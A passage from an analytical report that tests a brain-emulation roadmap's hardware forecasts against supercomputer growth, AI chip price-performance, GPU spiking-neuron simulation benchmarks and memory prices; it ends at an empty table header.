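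The price of hardware matters here as well as how fast it improves. If a new generation of chips fits twice as many transistors into the same area, but each square millimetre costs twice as much to make, the machine gets smaller while the price per transistor stays the same. Chip foundries rarely publish their prices, so it is hard to say how close recent generations have come to that point.

Owners also keep their machines longer. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines on each list were new, and the average machine was 1.26 years old. Strohmaier reported in 2018 that owners were using systems about twice as long as before. The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number on record by a wide margin. Shah reports that a supercomputer typically lasts five to six years, but that Japan's RIKEN research centre plans to run Fugaku for ten and Lawrence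 Livermore National Laboratory has kept some systems for seven to ten.

Old machines that stay on the list lower the performance of the 500th machine and the list's total, but they don't slow the fastest new machine. This is probably a large part of why the 500th machine's decade time since 2018 is twice the top machine's.

Finally, some computers never appear on the list. The Next Platform (2025) names the clusters at China's national laboratories and at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose operators don't submit results. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China had several exascale-class machines outside the list, so one of them may have reached an exaflop before Frontier did. LineShine was 22% faster than El Capitan when it first appeared on the list in June 2026, but an unlisted machine would have to be 44 times faster than LineShine to restore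 the roadmap's trend.

### What slower growth does to the dates

The table below recalculates the roadmap's supercomputer dates from Roadrunner's price in 2008, using three values for the time a tenfold improvement takes. The middle value is the average for the top-ranked supercomputer between 2008 and 2026, and the longest is the average for the 500th. Both use growth in speed as a stand-in for growth in FLOPS per dollar, as the roadmap did, so the resulting dates are too early if machines have become more expensive.

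| Budget and level | 3.7 years (roadmap) | 5.5 years (first machine) | 7.4 years (500th machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, spiking | 2026 | 2035 | 2044 |
| $1 million, electrophysiology | 2041 | 2057 | 2074 |
| $100 million, spiking | 2019 | 2024 | 2030 |
| $100 million, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2046 | 2059 |

At 5.5 years per tenfold gain instead of 3.7, each gain takes 1.8 years longer, so levels that need more gains are delayed longer. With $1 million, the spiking level was five tenfold gains away in 2008, so it is delayed by nine years. The electrophysiology level, nine gains away, is delayed by sixteen years, and the metabolome level, twelve gains away, by more than twenty.

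With $1 million, the roadmap's mid-century claim for the electrophysiology level requires tenfold growth every 4.7 years or less. Since 2008, neither the top-ranked supercomputer, the 500th, nor the sum of all 500 has grown that fast. The claim holds only with the $100 million budget and the growth rate of the very fastest machines. At the 500th machine's growth rate, the supercomputer dates for $1 million are a few years later than the roadmap's ordinary-computer dates of 2042 and 2068, although the supercomputer dates were supposed to be the optimistic ones.

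### Igarashi's expectation for exascale machines

In 2019 the computational neuroscientist Jun Igarashi expected the exascale machines of the 2020s to be able to run a spiking model on the scale of the whole human brain. This is a looser goal than emulation, because the model need not copy a particular person's brain. Five machines on the TOP500 list now reach an exaflop (10^18 flops) on Linpack, the requirement the roadmap prints for the spiking level. None reaches 10^19 flops, the product of the roadmap's own factors.

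Results are less encouraging on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, El Capitan 17.4 and Frontier 14.1, each about 1% of the machine's Linpack speed. Fugaku, a 2020 machine that is not exascale on Linpack, comes third with 16 petaflops. Exascale machines are therefore barely better than Fugaku for work limited by memory, even though they are much faster on Linpack.

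The HPCG record is also improving more slowly than the Linpack record. Summit led with 2.9 petaflops in 2018, and the best score has since grown at a rate of tenfold every nine years. At that rate, a machine would first reach 10^18 FLOPS on HPCG in about 2041. Nobody has shown that a human-scale spiking model would run as inefficiently as HPCG, but its memory traffic is probably closer to HPCG's than to Linpack's.

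### Has the growth moved to AI clusters?

One reply is that the list now misses much of the growth, because the companies that buy the most computing power build data centres for AI and few of them submit a Linpack score. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500's view that growth "has indeed shifted toward AI factories". According to TOP500, five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ITPro adds that their demand has made memory and other components harder for everyone else to buy, which helps explain the record low number of new supercomputers.

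The scale of these sites supports the argument. ITPro cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put the two largest at the combined equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI accelerator. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two sites together would reach about 2 × 10^21, roughly twenty times the roadmap's trend for a single machine in 2026.

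That figure is a peak speed at low precision, however, while the trend describes achieved speed at 64 bits. The difference can be very large on AI hardware. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine built from Nvidia's newer B200 chips, is 24 times faster on the mixed-precision benchmark than on ordinary Linpack. LineShine, which has no accelerators, is only 3.6 times faster.

TOP500 also describes the shift as one from capability systems, which run one very large problem across the whole machine, to capacity systems, which run many smaller ones. An emulation is one very large problem, because any neuron's spikes may be needed on the other side of the machine within milliseconds. Adding up the chips in several data centres therefore overstates the computing power a single brain model could use.

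AI demand may explain much of the stagnation on recent lists, but it can't explain the original slowdown. Performance growth slowed in 2008 for the 500th machine and in 2013 for the sum of all 500, well before AI companies were buying chips on the scale they do now.

For a forecast with a fixed budget, the more serious objection is that this growth combines better chips with more spending. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. That is much faster than the roadmap assumed, but part of the growth comes from customers buying more chips, just as part of the TOP500's growth before 2008 came from builders adding processors. A project with $1 million to spend benefits only from the falling cost per operation.

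## Do price gains in AI chips carry over to brain simulation?

AI chips now deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, a tenfold gain every 5.8 years. Brain simulations gain less because most of the recent improvement comes from circuits that multiply large matrices of low-precision numbers, while a simulation of spiking neurons spends most of its time moving data. Between a tenth and six-tenths of the trend seems to carry over to these simulations, depending on the hardware and the measure.

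### The price trend for AI chips

The latest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combined sales and prices for 24 AI accelerators. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. One dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is a gain of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a tenfold gain every 4.5 to 7.5 years.

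The record covers only three years, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The prices cover the chip or card but not the server. Google's and Amazon's chips are priced at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

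Other estimates, made with other methods, are mostly slower.

| Estimate | What it measures | Tenfold gain every |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar | 5.8 years (4.5–7.5) |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips to 2023 | 32-bit FLOPS per dollar | 7 years (5–9) |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOPS per dollar | 8.3 years |
| Rahman, leading data-centre GPUs | Performance per dollar, server included | 8.8 years |

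The two 32-bit rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The last row converts the 30% annual improvement reported in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Epoch AI, 2024). That estimate divides the cost of an eight-GPU server among its chips and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index. An older estimate, given in Epoch AI's earlier survey of GPU prices, is that FLOPS per dollar grows tenfold only every 14.7 years.

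### How much of the gain comes from lower precision

A chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Since 2017 Nvidia has also built matrix units into its data-centre chips. These only multiply blocks of numbers together, which is most of the computation in an artificial neural network. Epoch AI found that matrix units were on average about 5 times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip when they used 19-bit numbers, 8 times faster with 16-bit, 13 times with 8-bit and 18 times with 4-bit.

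Nvidia's data-centre chips show the two kinds of arithmetic drifting apart. The speeds below are peak figures from Epoch AI's hardware data, in teraflops.

| Chip | Release | Ordinary 32-bit | 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 (no matrix units) | 2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 20 | 310 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 35 |
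| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |

In nine years, 16-bit speed rose about 120-fold and ordinary 32-bit speed rose about sevenfold. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 at 32 bits.

Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, which uses the Blackwell Ultra chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it is only seven to nine times faster, depending on the version of the P100, so performance per dollar has improved only 1.3 to 1.6 times in nine years.

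Multiplying speed by bit width was meant to make precisions comparable. It cancels the gain from halving the width of each number, but not the gain from matrix units. The H100 performs 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, against 2.1 × 10^15 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

### What a spiking simulation does on a chip

Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, describe how a GPU simulator called NEST GPU stores and runs a network. Each connection is a record that holds the source neuron, the target neuron, a weight, a delay and a few labels. The simulator sorts these records by source and then by delay, so that everything one neuron sends out at the same moment sits together. Then it repeats the following steps, typically for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time:

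1. Update each neuron. Its voltage decays a little towards rest, its input is added, and if the voltage crosses a threshold the neuron fires. This is a short piece of arithmetic on a compact list, which suits a GPU well.
2. Put each new spike into a buffer and count the steps until its delay has passed.
3. Deliver the spikes that are due. For each outgoing connection the chip reads the record, finds the target neuron and adds the weight to its input. The targets lie all over memory.
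4. If the model includes learning, update the weights and write them back.

The standard test case is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. According to *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), ten seconds of its activity contain about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. Each simulated second takes 770 million neuron updates and 960 million synaptic events. If an update takes ten operations and a synaptic event two, running the model in real time needs about 10^10 FLOPS. A V100 GPU peaks at 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPS, some 1,600 times more, yet in the tests it ran the model slower than real time, so nearly all of its arithmetic capacity was idle.

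Matrix units do little to fill that gap. To use them, one could write the connections as a table with a row and a column for every neuron and multiply it by the list of spikes at every step. For the cortical model, the table has 5.9 billion entries, of which one in twenty is a real connection. An H100's matrix units could do this arithmetic eight times faster than real time. But in 16-bit numbers the table takes 12 gigabytes, and the H100 reads memory at 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the table would take 3.6 milliseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step, making the simulation 36 times slower than real time.

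AI programs avoid this problem by loading a weight once and applying it to many inputs. A single brain has only one set of inputs per step, so a simulator can't do this. It could read only the columns for neurons that had just fired, about 25 per step, but that would remove most of the arithmetic that justifies using matrix units, along with most of the traffic. In a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses, only one matrix entry in seven million would be a connection. Dense blocks might still work within small patches of tissue, since *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes the brain's wiring as locally dense and globally sparse.

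Low precision helps brain simulation, but less than it helps AI. A voltage near −65 millivolts stored as a 16-bit number can change only in steps of 0.06 millivolts, and many of the changes a simulator has to add up are smaller than that. Storing the distance from the resting voltage instead would help, but 32 bits is the safe choice for quantities that build up over thousands of steps. Synaptic weights need less precision. Sandberg and Bostrom cite geometrical arguments that a synapse holds three to five bits of information, which a 4-bit or 8-bit number could nearly or fully capture. But the synapse's address takes up four of the roadmap's eight bytes per synapse and can't shrink with the weight, so cutting the other four bytes to half a byte would reduce traffic by a factor of 1.8 at most. An AI model's weight matrix needs no addresses, because a number's position already identifies what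 it connects, so 4-bit storage gives the full eightfold saving over 32 bits.

Gains in general 32-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth therefore matter most for brain simulation. Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of machine-learning chips grew tenfold every 14 years (interval 11 to 17), while their 32-bit speed grew twice as fast.

### The same model on successive chips

The cortical model has run on enough GPUs to check this reasoning. The figures are seconds of computing per second of simulated brain activity, so a figure below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

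| GPU | Release | 32-bit teraflops | GeNN simulator | NEST GPU simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (data centre) | 2017 | 16 | 1.84 (2018), 2.16 (2020) | 1.64 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (consumer) | 2018 | 13 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| Titan RTX (consumer) | 2018 | 16 | 0.70 | – |
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 2022 | 83 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Senk and colleagues collected most of these results. The 2020 results for the V100 and 2080 Ti come from *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020), which also reports that the model took 62.7 seconds on an Intel i9 desktop processor. A gaming card of the same era ran the simulation about 60 times faster.

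The 4090 has 6.4 times the peak 32-bit speed of the 2080 Ti, and NEST GPU ran 2.7 times as fast on it. GeNN ran 2.6 times as fast on the 4090 as on the Titan RTX, with five times the peak arithmetic speed. In both cases, a little over half of the hardware gain carried over on a logarithmic scale. Neither comparison isolates the effect of hardware, because the simulators improved between tests and the two NEST GPU runs gave the model different background input. Software alone may explain much of the difference between the 2080 Ti and the Titan RTX, which use the same generation of chip. Senk and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the gains came from hardware and how much from software, partly because old versions of the programs are so hard to run on new machines.

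Memory bandwidth doesn't fully explain simulation speed either. The 2080 Ti beat the V100 by half with both simulators, although the V100 has more bandwidth and more peak arithmetic. This is probably because a small model leaves so little work in each 0.1-millisecond step that clock speed and the time needed to start each routine matter a lot. Senk and colleagues found that, across all the conventional processors and GPUs, simulation time fell roughly with the square of the manufacturing process size, as expected if speed were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip.

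Nvidia launched the 2080 Ti at $1,199 and the 4090 at $1,599, an increase of 14% after inflation. NEST GPU's speed per dollar therefore rose 2.4-fold in four years, a rate that would take about 10.6 years to produce a tenfold gain.

These runs also test the roadmap's method of estimating the computing power needed. Its factors for the spiking level give 10^4 operations a second per synapse, or 3 × 10^12 FLOPS for this model. Dividing the 4090's peak speed by that figure suggests that it should run the model 28 times faster than real time, but it ran only 3.7 times faster. The V100 ran at about a tenth of its predicted speed.

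Some of the fastest results rely on a shortcut that an emulation could not take, because it has to store one person's actual connections. The simulator replaces all the weights in a population with a single value and regenerates the connections from a random-number formula whenever it needs them. The model still passes the usual checks, which compare statistics of its activity. The shortcut requires a little more arithmetic but far less reading from memory, which makes the simulation faster on modern chips.

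### A human-scale run on 14,012 GPUs

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the largest test so far. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons joined by 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30.

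Lu and colleagues' model was not an emulation. They built the network from brain scans of one co-author, and such scans constrain how strongly regions connect but not which neuron connects to which. Neurons in the model's cortex had 1,000 inputs on average, while real ones can have 10,000. The team left out synaptic delays and learning, and matched the model to the slow blood-flow signals of a brain scanner.

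Arithmetic accounted for little of the running time. Each GPU held about six million neurons. Wang and Aimone estimate that the run had roughly a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine, or about 7 × 10^12 FLOPS per GPU. Even at a hundred operations per neuron, such a chip would update its neurons in under 0.1 milliseconds, but each simulated millisecond took 65 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory access and communication between GPUs. They placed neurons so that the most heavily loaded links carried about half the traffic, and routed spikes between groups of GPUs through designated bridges. Bandwidth still kept them from reaching biological scale and precision. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

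Wang and Aimone conclude that the largest computers are "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse, since this run used a tenth of an exascale machine for about a tenth of the brain's synapses. Their conclusion allows for a simulation that runs slower than real time. At the same efficiency, simulating the roadmap's 10^15 synapses in real time would need about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPS of peak speed, or more than a hundred exascale machines.

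The cortical model gives a similar figure. Three million copies contain 10^15 synapses, and running them in real time would take about 900,000 RTX 4090s, with a combined peak of 7.5 × 10^19 FLOPS. This estimate ignores traffic between cards and whether the cards could hold the data. Both estimates are near 10^20 FLOPS, which is ten times the product of the roadmap's factors and a hundred times its published figure of 10^18.

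A much older simulation shows that storing synapses accounts for much of this cost. Sandberg and Bostrom report that in 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors by generating random connections as he went instead of storing them. One second of activity took 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days, to simulate. The Fudan run used only about six times less processor time per synapse, despite more than a decade of progress in chips. The two models differ too much for a precise comparison, but memory traffic clearly does a lot to slow a brain model with real wiring.

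### Testing the roadmap's commodity formula

The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers gives 2.25 gigaflops (GFLOPS) per 2007 dollar for 2026. A 2007 dollar is worth about $1.55 in 2025 money. The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100 and the price of about $42,000 that its figures imply for a GB300. For consumer chips, it uses launch prices from 2022.

| Chip and arithmetic | GFLOPS per 2007 dollar | Multiple of the formula |
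|---|---|---|
| H100, 64-bit | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| H100, 32-bit | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| H100, 16-bit matrix | 59 | 26 |
| H100, 8-bit matrix | 118 | 52 |
| GB300, 32-bit | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| GB300, 16-bit matrix | 92 | 41 |
| GB300, 4-bit matrix | about 550 | about 250 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 32-bit | 73 | 33 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX, 32-bit | about 90 | about 40 |

The formula has worked well for general arithmetic on data-centre chips. Extrapolated from 2007, it comes within a factor of two of the H100 and the GB300, and including the cost of a server would narrow the gap. However, the table lists peak speeds, while the formula was based on benchmark results, which are lower.

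Consumer cards deliver 30 to 40 times more computation per dollar than the formula predicts. That equals about ten years of progress at the formula's rate, and would move the roadmap's date for the spiking level from 2042 to about 2032. The lead used to be larger, because GPUs gave brain simulation one large jump in price-performance and slower progress after it. The price of $0.20 per gigaflop that Sandberg and Bostrom mention for graphics chips in 2008 would have put them about 1,500 times ahead of the formula. From that price to the RX 7900 XTX's, 32-bit arithmetic on consumer cards became about 18 times cheaper in 14 years, or ten times cheaper every 11.5 years.

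Cheap cards are also hard to combine. Epoch AI warns that some chips with good price-performance lack the interconnect bandwidth or reliability for large clusters. An H100 exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own links, seven times the speed of the standard connection in an ordinary computer. A brain model spread over many thousands of cards needs those links, so a project may have to pay data-centre prices for arithmetic that costs 20 to 30 times less on a gaming card.

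### Does AI demand help or hurt?

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in a footnote that emulation might gain "several orders of magnitude" if it could run on cheap graphics chips. In an appendix, they argued that emulation could benefit from unrelated demand, as scientists already did by using chips that gamers had paid for. Their main worry there was that consumer computing might develop in a direction less suitable for emulation, for instance by giving up processing power to save electricity.

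A good deal of evidence supports the optimistic view that price gains in AI chips carry over to brain simulation. The cortical model took a minute to simulate each second of activity on a desktop processor, and it now runs faster than real time on a single gaming card. Golosio and colleagues credit AI, an industry "with huge financial resources", as a main force behind GPU development. Simulators benefit from the same fast memory and fast links that AI companies pay for. AMD's data-centre chips also still offer a lot of general-purpose arithmetic. The MI325X reaches 160 teraflops at 32 bits, twice as much as Blackwell Ultra. More detailed models may also suit these chips better. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and dendrites may eventually make the neurons take more computation than the synapses. An electrophysiology-level model does far more arithmetic for each number it fetches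 from memory, so it could use more of a chip's speed.

Yet the chips that are now the best value for AI companies are among the least suitable for brain simulation. On Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, nearly all of it in low-precision matrix arithmetic. Nvidia's 32-bit arithmetic per dollar fell by about a quarter between the H100 and the GB300. Chip makers have devoted their transistors to matrix units, so the worry of 2008 has come true in a form that Sandberg and Bostrom didn't describe. The fastest result on the cortical model, twenty times faster than real time, came from 35 boards of reprogrammable chips made on a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind the RTX 4090. Hardware designed around spikes can beat much newer GPUs, but it has no mass market, so there is no reason to expect its price to follow the AI trend.

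The evidence suggests that brain simulation benefited from the price gains GPUs had made by 2022, but has benefited less from the gains in AI chips since then. Hardware for a project starting today is cheap by 2008 standards, but its price will probably fall slowly.

### The share that applies

The share of the AI trend that carries over is the number of factors of ten a simulation gains in a given time, divided by the number the AI trend gains over the same period.

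| Measure of usable progress | Tenfold gain every | Share of the AI trend |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit FLOPS per dollar, machine-learning chips to 2023 | 7 years | 0.8 |
| Cortical model per dollar, consumer cards, 2018–2022 | 10.6 years | 0.55 |
| 32-bit FLOPS per dollar, consumer cards, 2008–2022 | 11.5 years | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 14 years | 0.4 |
| 32-bit FLOPS per dollar, Nvidia data-centre chips, 2016–2025 | about 50 years or more | 0.1 |

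The second row provides the most direct evidence because it measures a real simulation, but it covers only two cards and one program. The bandwidth row ignores price. Chips have become more expensive, so bandwidth per dollar has grown more slowly than the row shows. The last row matters most for a machine large enough to hold a human brain, though a change in Nvidia's designs or margins could quickly outdate it.

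The projected date depends heavily on how much of the AI price trend carries over to brain simulation. In 2007 money, $1 million buys 9 × 10^16 FLOPS of peak speed on the best consumer card in the test above, and the measured runs suggest that a real-time model at the spiking level needs about 10^20. That sum would buy enough speed around 2044 if the whole AI trend carried over, and in the early 2060s if half of it did.

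At the spiking level, the evidence suggests that a share of 0.1 to 0.6 of the price gains carries over. The most likely share is 0.4 to 0.5, which means a tenfold gain every 12 to 14 years. At the electrophysiology level, where arithmetic counts for more, the share could be as high as 0.8.

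## Does the price of memory set the date?

A spiking simulation on AI chips spends most of its time fetching synapse data from memory, so the price of memory may matter as much as the price of arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable well before processing. For the spiking level, their tables give 2019 for memory and 2042 for processing on ordinary computers. Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model, explaining in a footnote that the storage for any given level would very likely be available many years before the processing. Zanichelli and colleagues, by contrast, rank memory capacity and the links between chips ahead of processing power as limits on simulating mammalian brains.

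Whether the price of memory sets the date depends on the level of detail and on how fast the emulation has to run. The machine needs enough memory to hold the emulation, however slowly it runs. For a real-time emulation, the limit is arithmetic at the electrophysiology level and probably data movement at the spiking level. The price of memory has also fallen far more slowly than the roadmap projected. In August 2025, before the current shortage raised retail prices, a gigabyte cost about 16 times what the roadmap had projected for 2019.

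### Capacity, bandwidth and links

Capacity is the number of bytes a machine can hold. Bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read from its own memory each second, and interconnect bandwidth is the same measure for traffic between chips. The roadmap's memory dates cover capacity only.

Memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth have all grown more slowly than processing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOPS have grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. At those rates, tenfold growth takes 4.2, 9.8 and 13.7 years respectively. For capacity, they compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 41 teraflops and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, with El Capitan, which has 1.74 exaflops and 5.4 petabytes. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold, so El Capitan has about one-eightieth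 as much memory per FLOPS.

### The roadmap's memory forecast against actual prices

The roadmap's dates assume that $1 million buys 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes in 2019 and a million terabytes in 2029, which is $0.10 to $0.13 a gigabyte falling to $0.001, in 2007 dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated this by extending John McCallum's price series for DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, whose price had fallen tenfold every 4.8 years.

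AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* analysed the same series up to 2018. Over the whole record since 1957, the price fell tenfold every 5.1 years, close to the roadmap's figure. But from 2010 onwards it fell by only 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 14 years. A second dataset, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, gives 18.5 years. A forecaster who fitted one line to the full record in 2020 would therefore have overestimated the recent rate almost threefold, because fifty years of rapid progress outweigh the recent decade.

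| Date | Roadmap's trend, per gigabyte | Actual price, per gigabyte | Actual price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.13 | $2.20–3.10 (estimate) | 17–25 |
| August 2025 | $0.005 | $2.00 | about 380 |
| August 2026 | $0.003 | $7.40 | about 2,200 |
| 2029 | $0.001 | – | – |

All prices are in 2007 dollars. The 2019 estimate starts from the roadmap's 2010 price of $9.50 and applies the two slower rates. The last two prices come from Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026), which found that 32 gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard, cost at least $379 in August 2026, up from about $100 a year earlier. Retail kits are the right comparison because, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* explains, McCallum's series records the cheapest listed retail price.

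The flattening has a physical cause. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) attributes DRAM's long run of gains to Moore's law and Dennard scaling. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Transistors can keep shrinking for a while, but the capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Manufacturers have therefore made capacitors taller and narrower, which gets harder and more expensive with each generation.

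At the August 2025 price, the 8,000 terabytes of memory needed for the spiking level would have cost $25 million. If memory returned to that price and then fell at one of the slower rates, $1 million in 2007 money would buy 8,000 terabytes between about 2042 and 2048. The roadmap projected that memory would be 23 years ahead of processing at the spiking level, but that lead has disappeared.

### The shortage of 2026

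Memory then became much more expensive. *Will RAM Ever Be Cheap Again?* reports that the price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $6.84 to $27.20 in the last quarter of 2025, or from $3.40 to $13.60 a gigabyte. Contract prices for large buyers rose afterward.

| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract price on the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (forecast) |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
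| Q4 2026 | +10–20% (forecasts) |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% (forecast) |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% (forecast) |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each (forecast) |

Together, the 2026 changes amount to a five- to sixfold rise in one year, and the 2027 forecasts add another 8% to 31%. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 and the upper forecast for the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives the lower fourth-quarter forecast, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the forecasts for 2027. Nearly all these numbers come from one market researcher, TrendForce, so they aren't independent evidence. Its rival Counterpoint expects smaller rises and stable prices from about the middle of 2027.

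Memory prices are rising because of demand from AI data centres. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Manufacturers have moved production to the memory those companies want, and by June the shortage had spread to virtually every kind of memory, according to Han's *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (2026). In September, Han's *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026) forecast that the imbalance would worsen in 2027 as suppliers signed more long-term agreements. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) reports that price caps in such agreements cover almost half of the memory purchased. A one-off emulation project would have no such agreement and would pay the uncapped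 price.

TechSpot reported in August 2026 that a chart by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire showed memory prices back at 2007 levels, and that he called the rise a "historical anomaly". The August 2026 price matches the roadmap's inflation-adjusted trend line at mid-2010.

The 2026 price of memory is a poor guide to prices far in the future. Memory has always gone through booms and busts, because new factories take years to build and then all add supply at about the same time. At 14 years per tenfold gain, a fourfold price rise cancels about eight years of progress while it lasts. But the slowdown since 2010 matters more for a forecast that runs to the 2040s, because it has a physical cause and has already lasted through more than one cycle.

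The supply of memory would not stop a project that could pay for it. MegaObzor puts the DRAM industry's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $192.6 billion. At the August retail price, 8,000 terabytes would cost about $95 million, or 0.05% of that revenue.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and connects to it through thousands of short wires, so the processor can read it many times faster than ordinary memory. HBM has no falling price trend to extend. Between 2023 and 2025, its price per gigabyte rose by about 35%, as did its price per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 fell by about half over roughly the same period.

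Prices continue to rise in the newest figures. *LPDDR4 / DDR4 Memory Spot Price Index*, a price tracker, gives a contract price of $1.70 per gigabit ($13.60 per gigabyte) for HBM3e in March 2026. For its successor, HBM4, EconoTimes reports TrendForce's 2027 range as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte). Stanford warns that all such prices are analysts' estimates, because manufacturers sell HBM only to accelerator makers under confidential contracts.

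An emulation project couldn't buy HBM by itself. An H100 costs about $26,000 and holds 80 gigabytes, or $325 per gigabyte. A Blackwell Ultra costs about $42,000 and holds 288 gigabytes, or $146 per gigabyte. The 8,000 terabytes needed at the spiking level would cost $2.6 billion on H100s and $1.2 billion on Blackwell Ultras. The same capacity in HBM3e alone would cost $109 million at the March contract price.

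Memory per chip may even fall. According to ITHome, Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. That might suit AI companies, but a brain model that takes up a fixed number of bytes would need 50% more chips.

### When memory needs more chips than arithmetic

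Dividing the memory a model needs by the FLOPS it needs gives its required bytes per FLOPS. If a chip supplies less than that, the project has to buy extra chips for their memory, and some of their computing capacity goes unused. If the chip supplies more, the number of chips to buy depends on the FLOPS the model needs.

| Model or machine | Bytes per 1,000 FLOPS |
|---|---|
| Spiking level needs, with the roadmap's printed 10^18 FLOPS | 8 |
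| Spiking level needs, with the roadmap's factors multiplied correctly (10^19) | 0.8 |
| Electrophysiology level needs | 0.001 |
| Earth Simulator supplies (2004) | 240 |
| El Capitan supplies | 3.1 |
| H100 supplies, 32-bit peak | 1.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra supplies, 32-bit peak | 3.6 |

At the printed requirement, the spiking level needs more memory per FLOPS than any current machine in the table provides. A Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 × 10^9 bytes of memory and performs 8 × 10^13 FLOPS, so holding the required 8 × 10^15 bytes takes about 28,000 chips, while reaching 10^18 FLOPS takes 12,500. Memory therefore more than doubles the number of chips needed. The electrophysiology level needs about 35,000 chips for its 10,000 terabytes of memory but 125 million for its 10^22 FLOPS.

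| Requirement | H100s for memory | H100s for speed | Blackwell Ultras for memory | Blackwell Ultras for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
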